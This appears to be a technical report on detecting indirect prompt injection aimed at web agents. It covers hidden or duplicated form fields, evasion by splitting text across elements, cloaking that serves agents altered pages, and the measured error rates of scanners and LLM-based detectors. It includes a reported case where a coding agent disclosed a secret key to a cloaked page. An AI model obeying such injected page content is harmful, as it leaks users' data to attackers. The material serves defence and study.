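About 70% of these injections were in parts of the page that browsers never display. HTTP headers held 7,887 of them, and structured data, the machine-readable summaries that sites write for search engines, held 1,996. Another 675 were in comments and 221 in metadata. The remaining 4,608 were in ordinary page elements. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited those pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections were gone. Of the 2,939 they could still examine, 92% were hidden and 236 were visible.

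The 70% figure is less relevant to web agents than it seems. The page views that agents usually receive don't include HTTP headers, and a header cannot contain a form field. Many of these instructions were also meant for programs that collect web pages in bulk.

In the Common Crawl data, the sites' own operators placed 9,731 of the injections, or 81%. People who supply content to a platform, such as employers posting job advertisements, placed another 2,124, or 18%. Ordinary users placed 220, in comments and forum posts. Many operators wanted to keep scrapers away. Across all three data sources, 8,894 injections were meant to disrupt the model, usually by making it produce rubbish. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyright, and 3,096 to make bots reveal themselves (some injections fall into more than one category). Only 13 were meant to extract information. Nine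 of those targeted the AI system's own instructions, and four targeted secrets such as access keys.

Criminals use the same methods. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the security company Zscaler documented two campaigns that used CSS to hide agent instructions from human visitors. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Both pushed their sites up the search results so that agents would find them.

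Most of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' data were notices to scrapers, so their figures on hiding techniques are a poor guide to attacks on forms. For form fields, opacity is probably among the most important tests, even though transparency accounts for only 20 of the injections. Unlike a notice, which only has to be readable, a false field also has to accept typing. Nobody can type in a field that CSS has removed from display, but a transparent field like Liao and colleagues' still works.

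### Searching for known phrases

Keyword matching takes less computation than any other check a scanner can make, but it produces many false positives. Khodayari and colleagues reviewed 27,860 matches in Common Crawl and classed 12,075 as real injections, a precision of 43%. That figure is somewhat high because they counted every match in an HTTP header as real, reasoning that such a phrase has no innocent purpose there. Without the 5,408 header matches, 6,667 of the remaining 22,452 were real, or 30%.

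Most of the rest came from tutorials, documentation, code examples and news articles. Google ran a similar search of Common Crawl and reported an "overwhelming number" of false positives, many of them from research papers and security articles. Google removed the false positives with its Gemini model and human reviewers, according to SecurityWeek, but an automatic defence would have to work without the reviewers.

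Scanning is much more useful for a single site than a precision of 30% suggests. The false matches in Common Crawl appeared on about 10,700 of 1.2 billion pages, or nine in a million. They outnumbered real matches only because real injections were even rarer, appearing on about eight pages in a million. A shop that publishes nothing about prompt injection should see almost no false alarms, so its operator can let a match stop the release automatically. An agent that browses the whole web would lose access to a lot of security writing if it blocked every page with a match.

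Legitimate text for AI readers is also becoming common, which makes it harder to treat such text as a warning sign. Chen and colleagues found that 17% of the popular domains they examined publish a file called llms.txt, which describes the site for language models. On about 70 sites, the file contained instructions on how to describe the site, which pages to prefer or which products to recommend. These instructions aren't an attack on a form, though a competing operator may dislike them.

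It is harder to tell how many injections a phrase list misses. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 sentence patterns covered 95% of their injections, and they suggest that defences could achieve a lot by targeting those patterns. Doing so would remove the injections they found, but they found them by searching for known phrases, so the results were likely to resemble one another. The search could not count an injection worded as ordinary form guidance, because no phrase on the list would match it. The researchers describe their total as a lower bound and note that the list may also miss other languages and disguised text. Their data are therefore not evidence that injected form fields are rare.

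Chen and colleagues' results show the same weakness. To test their scanner, they made 1,480 pages from 40 articles and planted changes in them. The scanner found 97% of the changes, including every piece of text addressed to an agent, wherever they had put it. However, they had written that text with the same kinds of phrases that were in the scanner's word list. On the live web, they found four sites that served text addressed to AI systems only to visitors that identified themselves as AI systems. The word list detected one of these sites, and the researchers found the other three only by reading the text themselves.

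Liao and colleagues expected keyword filters to fail against their attack because its note is a normal sentence of the sort that real forms use to help people. A keyword list broad enough to catch it would also flag the help text on many legitimate forms. The note they wrote to obtain the user's whole request is longer and much more insistent, so a filter would have more wording to detect. Wu and colleagues' tests showed that an unneeded field can succeed with no instruction at all, which leaves a wording filter nothing to match.

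Splitting a sentence across many small elements also defeats a filter that reads one element at a time. Lan and Kaul's browser filter stopped none of the attacks that did this. Joining the text of neighbouring elements in page order before searching it fixes the problem.

### Why a scanner cannot just remove transparent elements

Liao and colleagues argued against deleting all elements with zero opacity, one way to remove hidden elements without relying on their wording. Many legitimate elements start at zero opacity because the page fades them in later, such as a menu that appears when the user clicks. Deleting them would break the page for visitors, and hiding them from the agent could leave it unable to find a control it needs.

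They did not measure how often this happens, but other examples are easy to find. Browsers give designers limited control over how a checkbox looks, so designers often draw their own and lay the real one over it at zero opacity, where it still receives the user's click. Forms that ask for a six-digit security code often work the same way, with one transparent text field over six drawn squares. In both cases the transparent element is the only part that works, so a rule that removed it would break the control.

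Some sites hide controls to catch bots. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) describes an online survey with a zero-opacity checkbox that people cannot see but an AI agent can tick. The paper lists hidden elements among the most widely recommended safeguards against automated survey respondents.

A scanner can reduce the problem by waiting for animations to finish, opening menus and ticking boxes. A field that eventually appears is less suspicious than one that never does. But a large form can have too many possible states for a scanner to try them all.

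### Combining the tests on one form

An injected duplicate has a set of properties that few legitimate fields share. Suppose a gift-card form has visible fields for the recipient's name and email address. It also contains four others:

- an order number in a field of the HTML type "hidden", which the browser never displays and nobody can type in;
- a gift message, which is transparent until the user ticks a box and then fades in;
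- a visible second email field, in which the user repeats the address;
- an injected copy of the recipient's name field, which is transparent and has a politely worded note in its aria-label.

The scanner examines the form before anyone has ticked the box. Different rules then give different results:

| Rule | Order number | Gift message | Repeated email | Injected copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a known injection phrase | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
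| Has zero opacity | Pass | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| Is invisible for any reason | Flag | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| Is invisible and accepts typing | Pass | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| Duplicates a visible field | Pass | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| Is invisible, accepts typing and duplicates a visible field | Pass | Pass | Pass | Flag |

Only the last rule separates the injected field from the other three. It works because a genuine page rarely needs an invisible field for something users can already type into a visible one. The rule applies no matter how closely an attacker has fitted the false field to the page's layout.

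Under this rule, a field is "invisible" if it fails any of the visibility tests in the earlier table, and it "accepts typing" if the browser currently lets a user place the cursor in it and enter text. The second condition prevents a common false alarm. Many pages contain one copy of a form for phones and another for larger screens, and CSS displays only one of them. Nobody can type in the copy that is not displayed, so the scanner ignores it. However, some agents set a field's value directly through a script instead of simulating keystrokes, and they could still fill in that copy. The developer of such an agent would have to count fields that are not displayed as well, and accept more false alarms.

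The third condition requires the scanner to recognise when two fields collect the same data. HTML's "autocomplete" attribute has standard values for data such as names, email addresses and card numbers, so two fields with the same value clearly match. If the attribute is missing, the scanner can compare the fields' internal names, labels and nearby text. Liao and colleagues' mirror injection copies the genuine field's naming, so it is easy to match. Their form injection doesn't, but its note has to mention the data it is meant to collect, and the scanner can use that to match it to the genuine field.

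*WebSentinel* (2026), a detector that uses a language model, similarly checks for duplicated identifiers and whether the duplicate adds new instructions or links. It treats an ordinary payment form as harmless unless misleading instructions come with it. The rule here is stricter because it flags a hidden duplicate even when no instructions accompany it.

Bot traps are the most likely source of false alarms. The survey checkbox would not be flagged, because nobody can type in a checkbox. But website owners also catch spam programs with invisible text fields, often with an inviting name such as "email", and these meet all three conditions. The site operator knows about its own traps and can list them as exceptions, preferably in a file that the page's developers cannot edit. An agent developer has no such list, but can hide every flagged field from the agent. Hiding a trap also helps the user,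 because an agent that fills it in may be blocked as a bot.

An operator can measure the rule's false alarm rate by running it on pages known to be clean. The miss rate is harder to measure. Testing the rule on Liao and colleagues' pages would be a reasonable start, but they cover only two designs of false field, and the rule fits both closely.

### What the combined rule misses

The rule depends on the scanner seeing the same page as the agent. A script could add the false field only after an action that the scanner never takes, or a site could send agents a different page. Khodayari and colleagues name the second possibility as a gap in their own study, since Common Crawl may receive a clean copy of a page that is contaminated for agents. Chen and colleagues found that between 3% and 5% of popular sites changed their content for a visitor that gave the name of a known AI system. Most of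 these sites also did so for an unknown bot, and very few of the changes contained text written for AI. An operator can check for such differences by loading each page twice, once as a normal browser and once under an agent's name, and comparing the fields. This check can miss sites that recognise an agent by its network address. An agent developer can avoid the problem by scanning the page in the agent's own browser immediately before the agent reads it.

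Some injections contain no field. For example, a product review can include a sentence that tells an agent to type something in the wrong place. Rules about fields can't detect this. Only the scanner's phrase list can, and it fails if the sentence reads like ordinary advice.

An attacker may not need to hide an injected field, because many users of agents never look at the page. This rule treats a visible duplicate the same way as the repeated email field and allows it.

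The rule's most serious gap is a field with no counterpart, such as the credit-card field on Wu and colleagues' course page. No other field there was for a card number, so the rule would pass it even if it were invisible. Dropping the third condition would catch the invisible version, but would also flag the gift message and the transparent security-code field. The rule would still miss a visible card field. To catch that, a detector has to judge whether a card number belongs on a page about choosing courses.

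## Detectors that judge whether an element belongs on the page

Fixed rules cannot determine what a page is for, so researchers have built detectors around language models. WebSentinel picks out suspicious elements and checks each one against the rest of the page. WebAgentGuard reads the page and the user's request while the agent is choosing its next action. BrowseSafe-Guard is a much smaller model trained on pairs of pages that differ only in the injection.

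### Checking each suspect element against the page

The method in *WebSentinel* has two steps. The first collects the parts of a page that earlier attacks have used, such as forms, duplicated elements, comments, messages and pop-ups. Matching patterns in the HTML is enough for most of these. A form sits between form tags, for example, and two elements with the same "name" or "id" count as duplicates. The code for pop-ups varies too much for this, so a language model looks for them. Patterns found 1% of the pop-ups in one test set, while the model found all of them once it had a carefully written prompt.

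In the second step, a language model examines one suspect element at a time, together with the page around it. It first states what the page is for and what the element does. It then answers five questions:

1. Does another element on the page have the same identifier?
2. Does another element already do the same job, such as asking for the same personal data?
3. Does the element pressure or mislead the reader, even softly?
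4. Does it ask for sensitive data in misleading language?
5. Does it have an innocent explanation, such as being an ordinary cookie notice?

A yes to any of the first four questions marks the element as contaminated, unless the answer to the fifth clears it. Each type of element also has a few questions of its own. One contaminated element is enough to flag the page.

Before the second step, the program shortens the page. It removes scripts, style rules, repeated parts of the DOM and long lists of attributes. It also removes content unrelated to the element being judged, such as a comment thread when that element is a pop-up. This cut the text by a factor of 11 and the running time by a factor of six, with no loss of accuracy.

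The developers removed parts of the design one at a time and tested each version on Liao and colleagues' pages, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model:

| Version | Contaminated pages missed | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| One yes-or-no question instead of the checks | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Suspect element without the page around it | 49.7% | 54.8% |
| Whole page without picking out suspect elements | 62.3% | 39.5% |

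An injected field can look ordinary on its own, so a detector has to check the rest of the page to determine whether the user already has a place to enter the same information.

The 62.3% probably exaggerates the value of picking out elements first. PromptArmor, a simpler detector, also gives GPT-4o the whole page and asks whether it contains an injected instruction, but it missed only 1.8% of the same pages. The model and input were nearly the same, so most of the gap must come from the prompt's wording.

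The method needs a separate model call for each suspect element. Liao and colleagues' pages had between three and four such elements on average, but the clean forum and software-project pages in the tests had about 30. That many calls is practical for an operator scanning a few hundred pages before a release, but less so for an agent that has to check every page it visits.

### Reading the page alongside the agent

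*WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) runs its detector, called the guard, in parallel with the agent instead of before it. At each step, both receive the user's request and the same screenshot and page text. The agent proposes an action while the guard writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. If the guard finds no injection, the action goes ahead. If it finds one, the system asks the user for approval and ends the task if the user doesn't give it.

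Running the guard in parallel with the agent avoids a delay because the guard finishes first. The 4-billion-parameter version takes 2.2 seconds per page and the 8-billion-parameter version takes 3.2 seconds, while the agents in the tests took between 5.4 and 7.7 seconds to choose an action. A separate guard also has no task to finish, which matters because a model that can recognise an injection may still follow it while working on a task.

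The developers made their own training data. They had GPT-5 write web pages on 164 topics in 230 visual styles, then inserted instructions from a public collection at random points in some of them. Training had two stages:

1. The guard learned to imitate GPT-5's written reasoning on 1,921 examples.
2. It then practised on 3,454 more. For each one it produced five answers, and an answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and in the required format, or 0 otherwise.

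The second stage scores each answer against the other four:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the five rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the five rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and a positive Aᵢ makes similar answers more likely. If all five rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from them. This happened to the larger model when the developers skipped the first stage. It rarely used the required format, earned no rewards and did not improve.

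The guard was trained on pages containing inserted instructions rather than false form fields, so to succeed on Liao and colleagues' pages it would have to generalize to a different kind of attack. Its developers published two cases in which it detected the injected instruction early in its reasoning, then lost track of it and classified the page as clean.

### Learning from pairs of pages

Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet, built BrowseSafe-Guard by training a 30-billion-parameter model on 11,039 pages of HTML (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025, *BrowseSafe*). The detector splits long pages into chunks and flags a page if any chunk looks malicious. In Perplexity's own test, it caught 84% of contaminated pages and flagged about 2% of clean ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of contaminated pages it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, fell from 0.905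 to 0.788 when injections sat in parts of the page that the training data had not covered.

A detector may also learn to recognise sites instead of injections if its contaminated training pages come from one set of sites and its clean pages from another. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by using 38,675 pairs, each containing the same page with and without an injection. Most of the injections come from live websites that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. BrowseSafe-Guard consists of two models trained on these pairs, one for text and one for screenshots, each with only 0.8 billion parameters.

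Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which is a number that measures how wrong it is. For each pair, the loss is:

L = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

The contaminated page is x⁺ and the clean page is x⁻. The function f gives each page a score that rises with the model's estimate of how likely the page is to contain an injection. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalises a wrong verdict on a single page. For a score z, the penalty is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ) if the page is contaminated and ln(1 + eᶻ) if it is clean.

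The last term compares the two pages. Softplus(z) is ln(1 + eᶻ), which is close to zero when z is very negative and grows steadily when z is positive. The term therefore stays large until the contaminated page scores well above the clean one. The margin m sets how large that gap should be, and λ sets the term's weight. For the text model, m is 0.5 and λ is 0.75.

Suppose the model rates both pages as suspicious because of their topic, scoring the contaminated one 2.0 and the clean one 1.8. The loss is about 1.68, of which 1.04 comes from judging each page separately and 0.64 from comparing the two. If it scores them 2.0 and −2.0 instead, the loss drops to about 0.15. If it gives both pages the same score, the loss cannot fall below 1.42. Since the pages share their topic, layout and source, the model can reduce the loss further only by using the injection to tell them apart.

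The text model scans a new page in overlapping windows of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) and gives the page the highest score of any window. This stops a long page from diluting the score of a short injection, but it suits persuasive wording better than false fields. Form fields can take up so much HTML that an injected copy and the genuine field may never appear in the same window. The model also doesn't receive the user's request. It can detect text that reads like an injection, but it has little basis for determining whether a field is redundant.

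### Results on environmental injection pages

*WebSentinel* has the most direct comparison, which tests several detectors on 2,542 of Liao and colleagues' contaminated pages and on 76 clean pages from Mind2Web, the collection they used.

| Detector | What it reads | Contaminated pages missed | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebSentinel | Suspect elements and a shortened page | 1.2% | 1.3% |
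| PromptArmor | Page text | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| BrowseSafe (2025 version) | Page text | 74.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | Screenshot | 84.7% | 1.3% |
| DataSentinel | Page text | 0% | 100% |

DataSentinel, which looks for text that can divert a language model from its instructions, caught every attack here only because it flagged every page. WebSentinel does slightly better than PromptArmor on these pages. Its extra components helped mainly on a set of pop-up attacks, where it missed about 1% and PromptArmor missed 65%.

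BrowseSafe's poor result more likely comes from failing to recognise the notes as attacks than from the length of the pages. The developers also gave it just the suspect elements that WebSentinel had picked out, and it still missed 71%. BrowseSafe's training examples mostly told an agent to send data to an outside address, whereas Liao and colleagues' notes only say where to type something.

The smaller version of WebAgentGuard caught 96% of a sample of Liao and colleagues' pages, and the larger version caught 94%. The sample had no clean pages, so these figures don't show how often WebAgentGuard raises false alarms, and DataSentinel's result shows that a detector with a high catch rate can still raise many. On a separate set that mixed pop-up attacks with clean pages, the larger version caught 90% of the attacks. The published accuracy and precision imply that it also flagged about 8% of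 the clean pages.

GPT-4o's detection rate varies widely between studies. It caught 15% of the injected pages in *WebSentinel* and 78% in *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) when given only screenshots, and 93% in *WebAgentGuard*, where it also had the page text and the user's request. *WAInjectBench* left out every injection without an explicit instruction, on the grounds that those do not change the screenshot. The studies also used different prompts and samples. The 15% in *WebSentinel* makes sense if most of its injections were invisible.

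### How far the evidence reaches

Liu and colleagues also tested text detectors, and their results suggest that these pages were an easy test. Two people checked 248 pieces of injected text from Liao and colleagues' attack for explicit instructions and found them in only 62. PromptArmor caught 92% of those 62, and Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier with 86 million parameters, caught all of them. None of the five text detectors caught any of the other 186.

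Yet PromptArmor caught 98% of the pages in WebSentinel's test, and Prompt Guard 2 caught 93% of those in WebAgentGuard's. If these two detectors miss text without an explicit instruction, nearly all the pages in both tests must have had one. The high catch rates are therefore weak evidence of how well detectors catch fields without an instruction, which worked just as well against agents in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

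WebSentinel could in principle catch such fields, because it checks for duplicates and whether a form suits the page. But its prompt also states that an element without misleading instructions is usually harmless. These two pieces of guidance conflict on the course page with a credit-card field, and the developers did not test a case like it.

The false alarm rate is even less certain. WebSentinel's 1.3% is one page out of 76, so the true rate could plausibly be anything from almost zero to about 7%. The clean pages also had no duplicated elements, while the contaminated pages averaged 0.4 each. The study's other four sets of clean pages had no duplicates either, so a program that flagged every duplicate would have raised no false alarms on any of the clean pages. Real sites do contain duplicates, so an operator would first need to test the detector on pages that have them.

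A detector also cannot find a note that has been cut from its input. Two of Liao and colleagues' three designs put the note in an attribute such as the aria-label, so a detector would miss those notes if its input left out such attributes.

| Detector | What happens to attributes | Can it find a note in an aria-label? |
|---|---|---|
| WebSentinel | Long lists go from the page, but the suspect element arrives separately | Yes, if the note is on a suspect element |
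| WebAgentGuard | All attributes go | No |
| BrowseSafe | Stay, because it reads raw HTML | Yes |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Depends on the page view | Yes in HTML or the accessibility tree; generally not in Markdown or a screenshot |

WebAgentGuard removes HTML attributes from its input to save space, on the assumption that web agents do not perceive them directly. However, any agent that reads HTML or the accessibility tree does, including the one Liao and colleagues attacked. If an attacker put an instruction in the aria-label of an invisible field, it would be missing from both the text and the screenshot that the guard receives. The guard's high detection rate probably comes from pages where the injected instruction was ordinary text. Keeping aria-labels, placeholders and field names would lengthen the input only slightly and close most of this gap, although the guard would need retraining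 on pages that contain them.

### Newer results on false alarms, cost and page views

*BrowseSafe++*, from October 2026, has far more clean pages than the other studies. The developers tested BrowseSafe-Guard and 16 general models on 9,175 pairs that they had kept out of training. The strongest general model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The miss rates below follow from the published accuracy and false alarm rates:

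| Page view | BrowseSafe-Guard: missed | BrowseSafe-Guard: false alarms | GPT-6 Astra: missed | GPT-6 Astra: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 2.1% | 1.4% | 3.5% | 14.3% |
| Markdown | 6.2% | 7.4% | 3.3% | 15.1% |
| Accessibility tree | 8.1% | 5.8% | 3.9% | 13.8% |
| Screenshot | 7.2% | 6.1% | Not tested | Not tested |

Even a very capable model flags about one clean page in seven when it has only a general prompt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% of clean HTML pages but missed about 20% of the contaminated ones. BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection, so it would probably do less well on pages from elsewhere.

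Its developers also tried a stricter threshold, which brought the false alarm rate to about 1% in all three text views. The miss rate rose to about 3% in HTML, but to about 16% in Markdown and the accessibility tree. An agent developer who wants few false alarms should therefore scan the HTML, even if the agent itself works from a simpler view.

Scanning more than one view can also help, because models often miss an attack in one view and find it in another. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, caught 74% of attacks in its best view and 88% when a flag in any of the three text views counted. But false alarms add up too. When Liu and colleagues counted a flag from any of five text detectors, the false alarm rate was nearly the sum of the individual rates.

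BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model, costs about $0.18 per thousand pages on a rented processor and takes between 0.08 and 0.21 seconds per page of text. The leading general models cost between $19 and $181 per thousand pages. A shop that scans 200 pages before each release can afford either, but a company whose browser reads millions of pages a day can realistically run only the small model on all of them.

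However, these results apply mostly to a different kind of attack. About 96% of the injections use explicit wording, and only 183 of the 38,675 pairs are checkout pages. The developers did not test the detector on Liao and colleagues' pages. They also found their injections with an existing classifier and a list of typical phrases, then kept those that a panel of language models recognised, so the data includes few attacks that such models cannot recognise.

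It is unclear how many of the injections are invisible. The developers kept a pair only if the injection appeared in all four views, including the screenshot, which should rule out anything a person cannot see. But their appendix lists 586 injections in hidden text, 486 in hidden form fields and 246 in HTML comments. The developers moved some injections, so these labels may describe where each one sat on its original page, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Until someone resolves it, the benchmark cannot show how well a detector finds invisible fields.

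### What an automatic system can do with a flag

The rarity of contaminated pages is a problem even for WebSentinel. Suppose an agent's browser scans 10,000 pages, 10 of them contaminated, with a miss rate of 1.2% and a false alarm rate of 1.3%:

correct flags = 10 × (1 − 0.012) ≈ 10

false flags = 9,990 × 0.013 ≈ 130

Only about 7% of the flags are correct. The sample of 76 pages is too small to rule out a false alarm rate of 7%, which would produce about 700 false flags. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.1%. Showing that a detector achieves that rate takes a test of about 3,000 clean pages with no false alarms.

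The live pages behind *BrowseSafe++* showed a similar pattern. The classifier and the phrase list flagged about 1.09 million distinct pages as possible injections, and the panel of models confirmed 5.3% of them. An automatic system can respond to a flag in several ways, and the best choice depends on how serious a mistake would be.

A site operator can refuse to publish a new version of the site if the detector flags any page in it. On a site with 200 pages, a false alarm rate of 1.3% would produce two or three false flags per scan and hold up nearly every release. The operator can avoid most of these by scanning only the forms and fields that have changed since the last approved build. If the detector flags a changed page, the system can keep the old version of that page live and publish the rest.

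**Removing the element.** This does less damage than blocking a page, but the detector has to identify the right element. *WebSentinel* measures this with the Jaccard coefficient, which compares the set of injected elements S with the set S′ that the detector marked:

J = |S ∩ S′| ÷ |S ∪ S′|

A score of 1 is a perfect match. If a page has one injected field and the detector marks both that field and the genuine one, the score is ½. WebSentinel averaged 0.98 on Liao and colleagues' pages. Errors could still do harm with a mirrored field, because a system that removed the genuine field by mistake would leave the agent with only the false one. A safer rule is to hide both fields from the agent when the detector cannot tell them apart, though the agent may then be unable to finish the form. The developers left repairing contaminated pages to future work, so they did not measure how often agents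 succeed on a page after a removal.

BrowseSafe replaces a flagged page with a short notice and lets the agent look for another way to do the task. The notice does not quote the injection, because the agent might follow it. In tests with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the agent, the BrowseSafe-Guard detector blocked 6.9% of clean pages, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 97.9% to 91.2%. Nearly every false alarm led to a failed task, so the agent seldom found another way.

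WebAgentGuard ends the task if it flags a page and nobody approves the next action. This is very effective against visible attacks. On imitation Amazon pages with malicious pop-ups, it cut the attack success rate against one agent from 96.5% to zero. But a false alarm loses all of the user's progress, and false alarms are more likely in longer tasks. With a false alarm rate of 1.3% per page, a task that visits 20 pages would have a 23% chance of ending early if the errors were independent. Pages on one site share a design, though, so false alarms would tend to cluster on particular sites.

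The guard's developers measured how it affected agents' success rate on simulated shopping and map websites with no attacks. Without anyone to confirm flagged actions, the guard lowered the success rate on both. The developers call the drop slight but give no figure in the text, and say it was larger for shopping, where tasks take more steps. When a user could confirm a flagged page once, the success rate partly recovered. Without that confirmation, an agent developer has to accept the full drop or choose a milder response than ending the task.

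## Monitoring a site after release

A clean scan applies to a page at one moment, and a live page keeps changing even when its operator releases nothing new. Outside scripts can change, as in the Optimizely attack. Advertisements rotate, and users post reviews and comments. The scan may also have missed a malicious script that was already on the page but inactive until a certain date or until a certain kind of visitor arrived.

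A page can even change during a single visit, after the agent captures it but before the browser carries out the agent's action. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) attributes this gap to the time a language model needs to choose an action. The browser then applies the action to the changed page.

### Checking the live site against the approved release

An operator can repeat the build comparison on the live site. The check has to run from outside the company's network, because a copy on an internal server may lack the third-party scripts and advertisements that visitors receive.

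1. Load each page that asks for personal data in a full browser, at irregular times.
2. Wait for the scripts to finish, then fill in the form with made-up data, since some fields appear only after a click.
3. List the fields as in the build comparison, and record the HTTP headers, a hash of each script and the address of every outgoing request.
4. Compare this record with the one from the approved release.
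5. Respond automatically to any difference, and keep a dated copy of the page as evidence.

The right response depends on what changed and where the change came from. An automated browser can record which script created an element or sent a request.

| What changed | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| The site's own code added a field | Restore the last approved release |
| An outside script added a field or contacted a new host | Take that script off the page |
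| An outside script changed, but the fields and hosts did not | Save the new copy and alert the operator |
| A security header is missing or weaker | Restore the approved header |

Restoring an earlier release would not have helped Optimizely's customers, because the earlier release loaded the same snippet. An operator needs a way to switch off each outside script separately, and should test beforehand that the shop works without it. Then a false alarm interrupts an advertising or testing tool, but customers can still buy things.

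Frequent checks matter because an attack may be short. If checks run every T hours and an injection stays up for d hours, where d is less than T, the chance that a check runs while the injection is up is d ÷ T. A weekly check would have had about a 10% chance (16 ÷ 168) of catching the Optimizely code in the 16 hours before the mass cleanup, while an hourly check would have caught it after half an hour on average.

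These figures assume that every visitor gets the injection. If it appears in only a share p of page loads, the chance of seeing it at least once in n loads is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If it appears in one load in a thousand, the operator would need about 3,000 loads for a 95% chance of seeing it, which takes four months at one load an hour.

A small script in visitors' browsers can list the page's fields and report any that are not in the approved release. It covers every visit, including those by agents, and does not need to collect what anyone types. However, it cannot read the contents of an advertisement's frame if the frame comes from another host, and a malicious script on the same page could interfere with it.

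### The payment card rules as a model

Many shops already have to do part of this. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets rules for businesses that handle card payments, and two of its requirements concern scripts on payment pages. Both took full effect on 1 April 2025, according to *PCI DSS Requirement 6.4.3* by Jscrambler, which sells protection for such scripts.

Requirement 6.4.3 covers which scripts may run. According to a presentation from the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, a site must keep an inventory of scripts with a written reason for each, confirm that each one is authorised, and assure its integrity. Under the guidance for version 4.0, the only acceptable reason was that the page needed the script to take a payment. Version 4.0.1 allows any business or technical reason, a change that Jscrambler's *PCI DSS 4.0.1 Released*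 calls a significant weakening. A shop can therefore justify keeping a testing tool like Optimizely's on its checkout page.

Under Requirement 11.6.1, the merchant needs a mechanism that alerts staff to unauthorised changes in the page "as received by the consumer browser", as the compliance service Securitm reproduces the wording. The mechanism has to run at least weekly, or at an interval the merchant sets through a formal risk analysis.

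The current text is narrower than the one it replaced. Securitm's copy of the older text covers all HTTP headers and "the contents of payment pages", while the current text covers only the contents of scripts and headers that affect security. It therefore no longer requires an alert when an attacker adds a false field to the HTML without changing a script. Script monitoring may still catch this attack indirectly, because the attacker usually needs a script to send the stolen data away, but not if an already approved script sends it.

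An operator who wants to protect agents' users would have to go beyond the standard in other ways too. Both requirements apply only to payment pages, so they don't cover a form that asks for a passport number or a gift recipient's name. Requirement 11.6.1 also requires only an alert, which leaves the response to a person. Commercial monitoring can run more often than the weekly minimum. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, offers continuous monitoring that raises an alert when a payment page's scripts, connections or cookies change, but form fields are not on that list.

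The rules are still changing. The council took comments on version 4.0.1 between 3 June and 20 July 2026, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*. In August it made the two requirements harder to avoid. Some merchants could previously agree with their assessor that the requirements did not apply to them, but they now have to consult their acquiring bank and the card brands first, according to Reflectiz's *PCI Council Revises FAQ 1331*.

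### When agents get a different page

Monitoring fails if the monitor and the agent receive different pages. Showing different visitors different content is called cloaking, and spammers have long used it to show search engines a more attractive page than people see. A server can recognise an agent by the name in its User-Agent header, by its network address, or by traces of automation software. A script in the page can also detect the agent and change the content after the page has loaded.

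Cloaking against agents can be very simple. In October 2025 the AI security company SPLX built test sites that served altered content to AI crawlers, using what The Hacker News (2025) describes as a "trivial" check of the visitor's declared name. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, tested a site that showed people ordinary programming documentation but served agents a request to authenticate with a secret key from the user's computer. The coding tool Cursor disclosed the key with each of three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The test covered one page and one tool, with models from 2025, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work now.

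In October 2026, Chen and colleagues looked for cloaking by requesting 19,678 pages from 4,705 popular sites under 15 identities, including AI agents, search crawlers, Firefox and an invented bot. In the main survey, the requests differed from an ordinary Chrome request only in the declared identity, except that one client also requested Markdown.

The main difficulty is that most pages vary between visits anyway. When the researchers simply compared two Chrome copies of each page, 7.2% of sites appeared to treat Chrome differently from Chrome. The same comparison flagged 7.7% to 8.9% of sites for AI names, so it could not separate cloaking from ordinary change. They therefore fetched each page in Chrome before and after the other identities, and measured:

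Δ = min[δ(C₁, A), δ(C₂, A)] − δ(C₁, C₂)

C₁ and C₂ are the two Chrome copies, and A is the agent's copy. The function δ splits each text into overlapping five-word sequences and gives the share of sequences that the two texts do not have in common. Suppose the Chrome copies differ by 0.10 and the agent's copy differs from the closer of them by 0.30. Then Δ is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, which is above the study's threshold of 0.05, so the page counts as altered.

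Injecting twenty words into a thousand-word page would raise this score by only about 0.02, so the researchers also counted words that appeared in the agent's copy but in neither Chrome copy, after subtracting the page's normal turnover. To measure false alarms, they fetched a third Chrome copy at a random point and treated it as an agent's copy.

| Declared identity | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered the page |
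|---|---|---|
| Chrome (third copy) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Invented bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User (Anthropic) | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | 21.2% | 4.6% |

Refusals were far more common than altered pages. In the clearest case of cloaking, a major news publisher served pages with a bank's sponsored text to every AI identity, but not to Chrome or Google's search crawler. Chen and colleagues did not report any site that used cloaking to steal data.

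Their method compares words, so it would probably miss a false field with little or no text. The main survey also did not run the pages' scripts, so it could not detect fields that scripts add. An operator looking for injected fields should use the same design but compare lists of fields collected in a full browser. This takes two ordinary visits, to measure normal variation, with an agent's visit in between.

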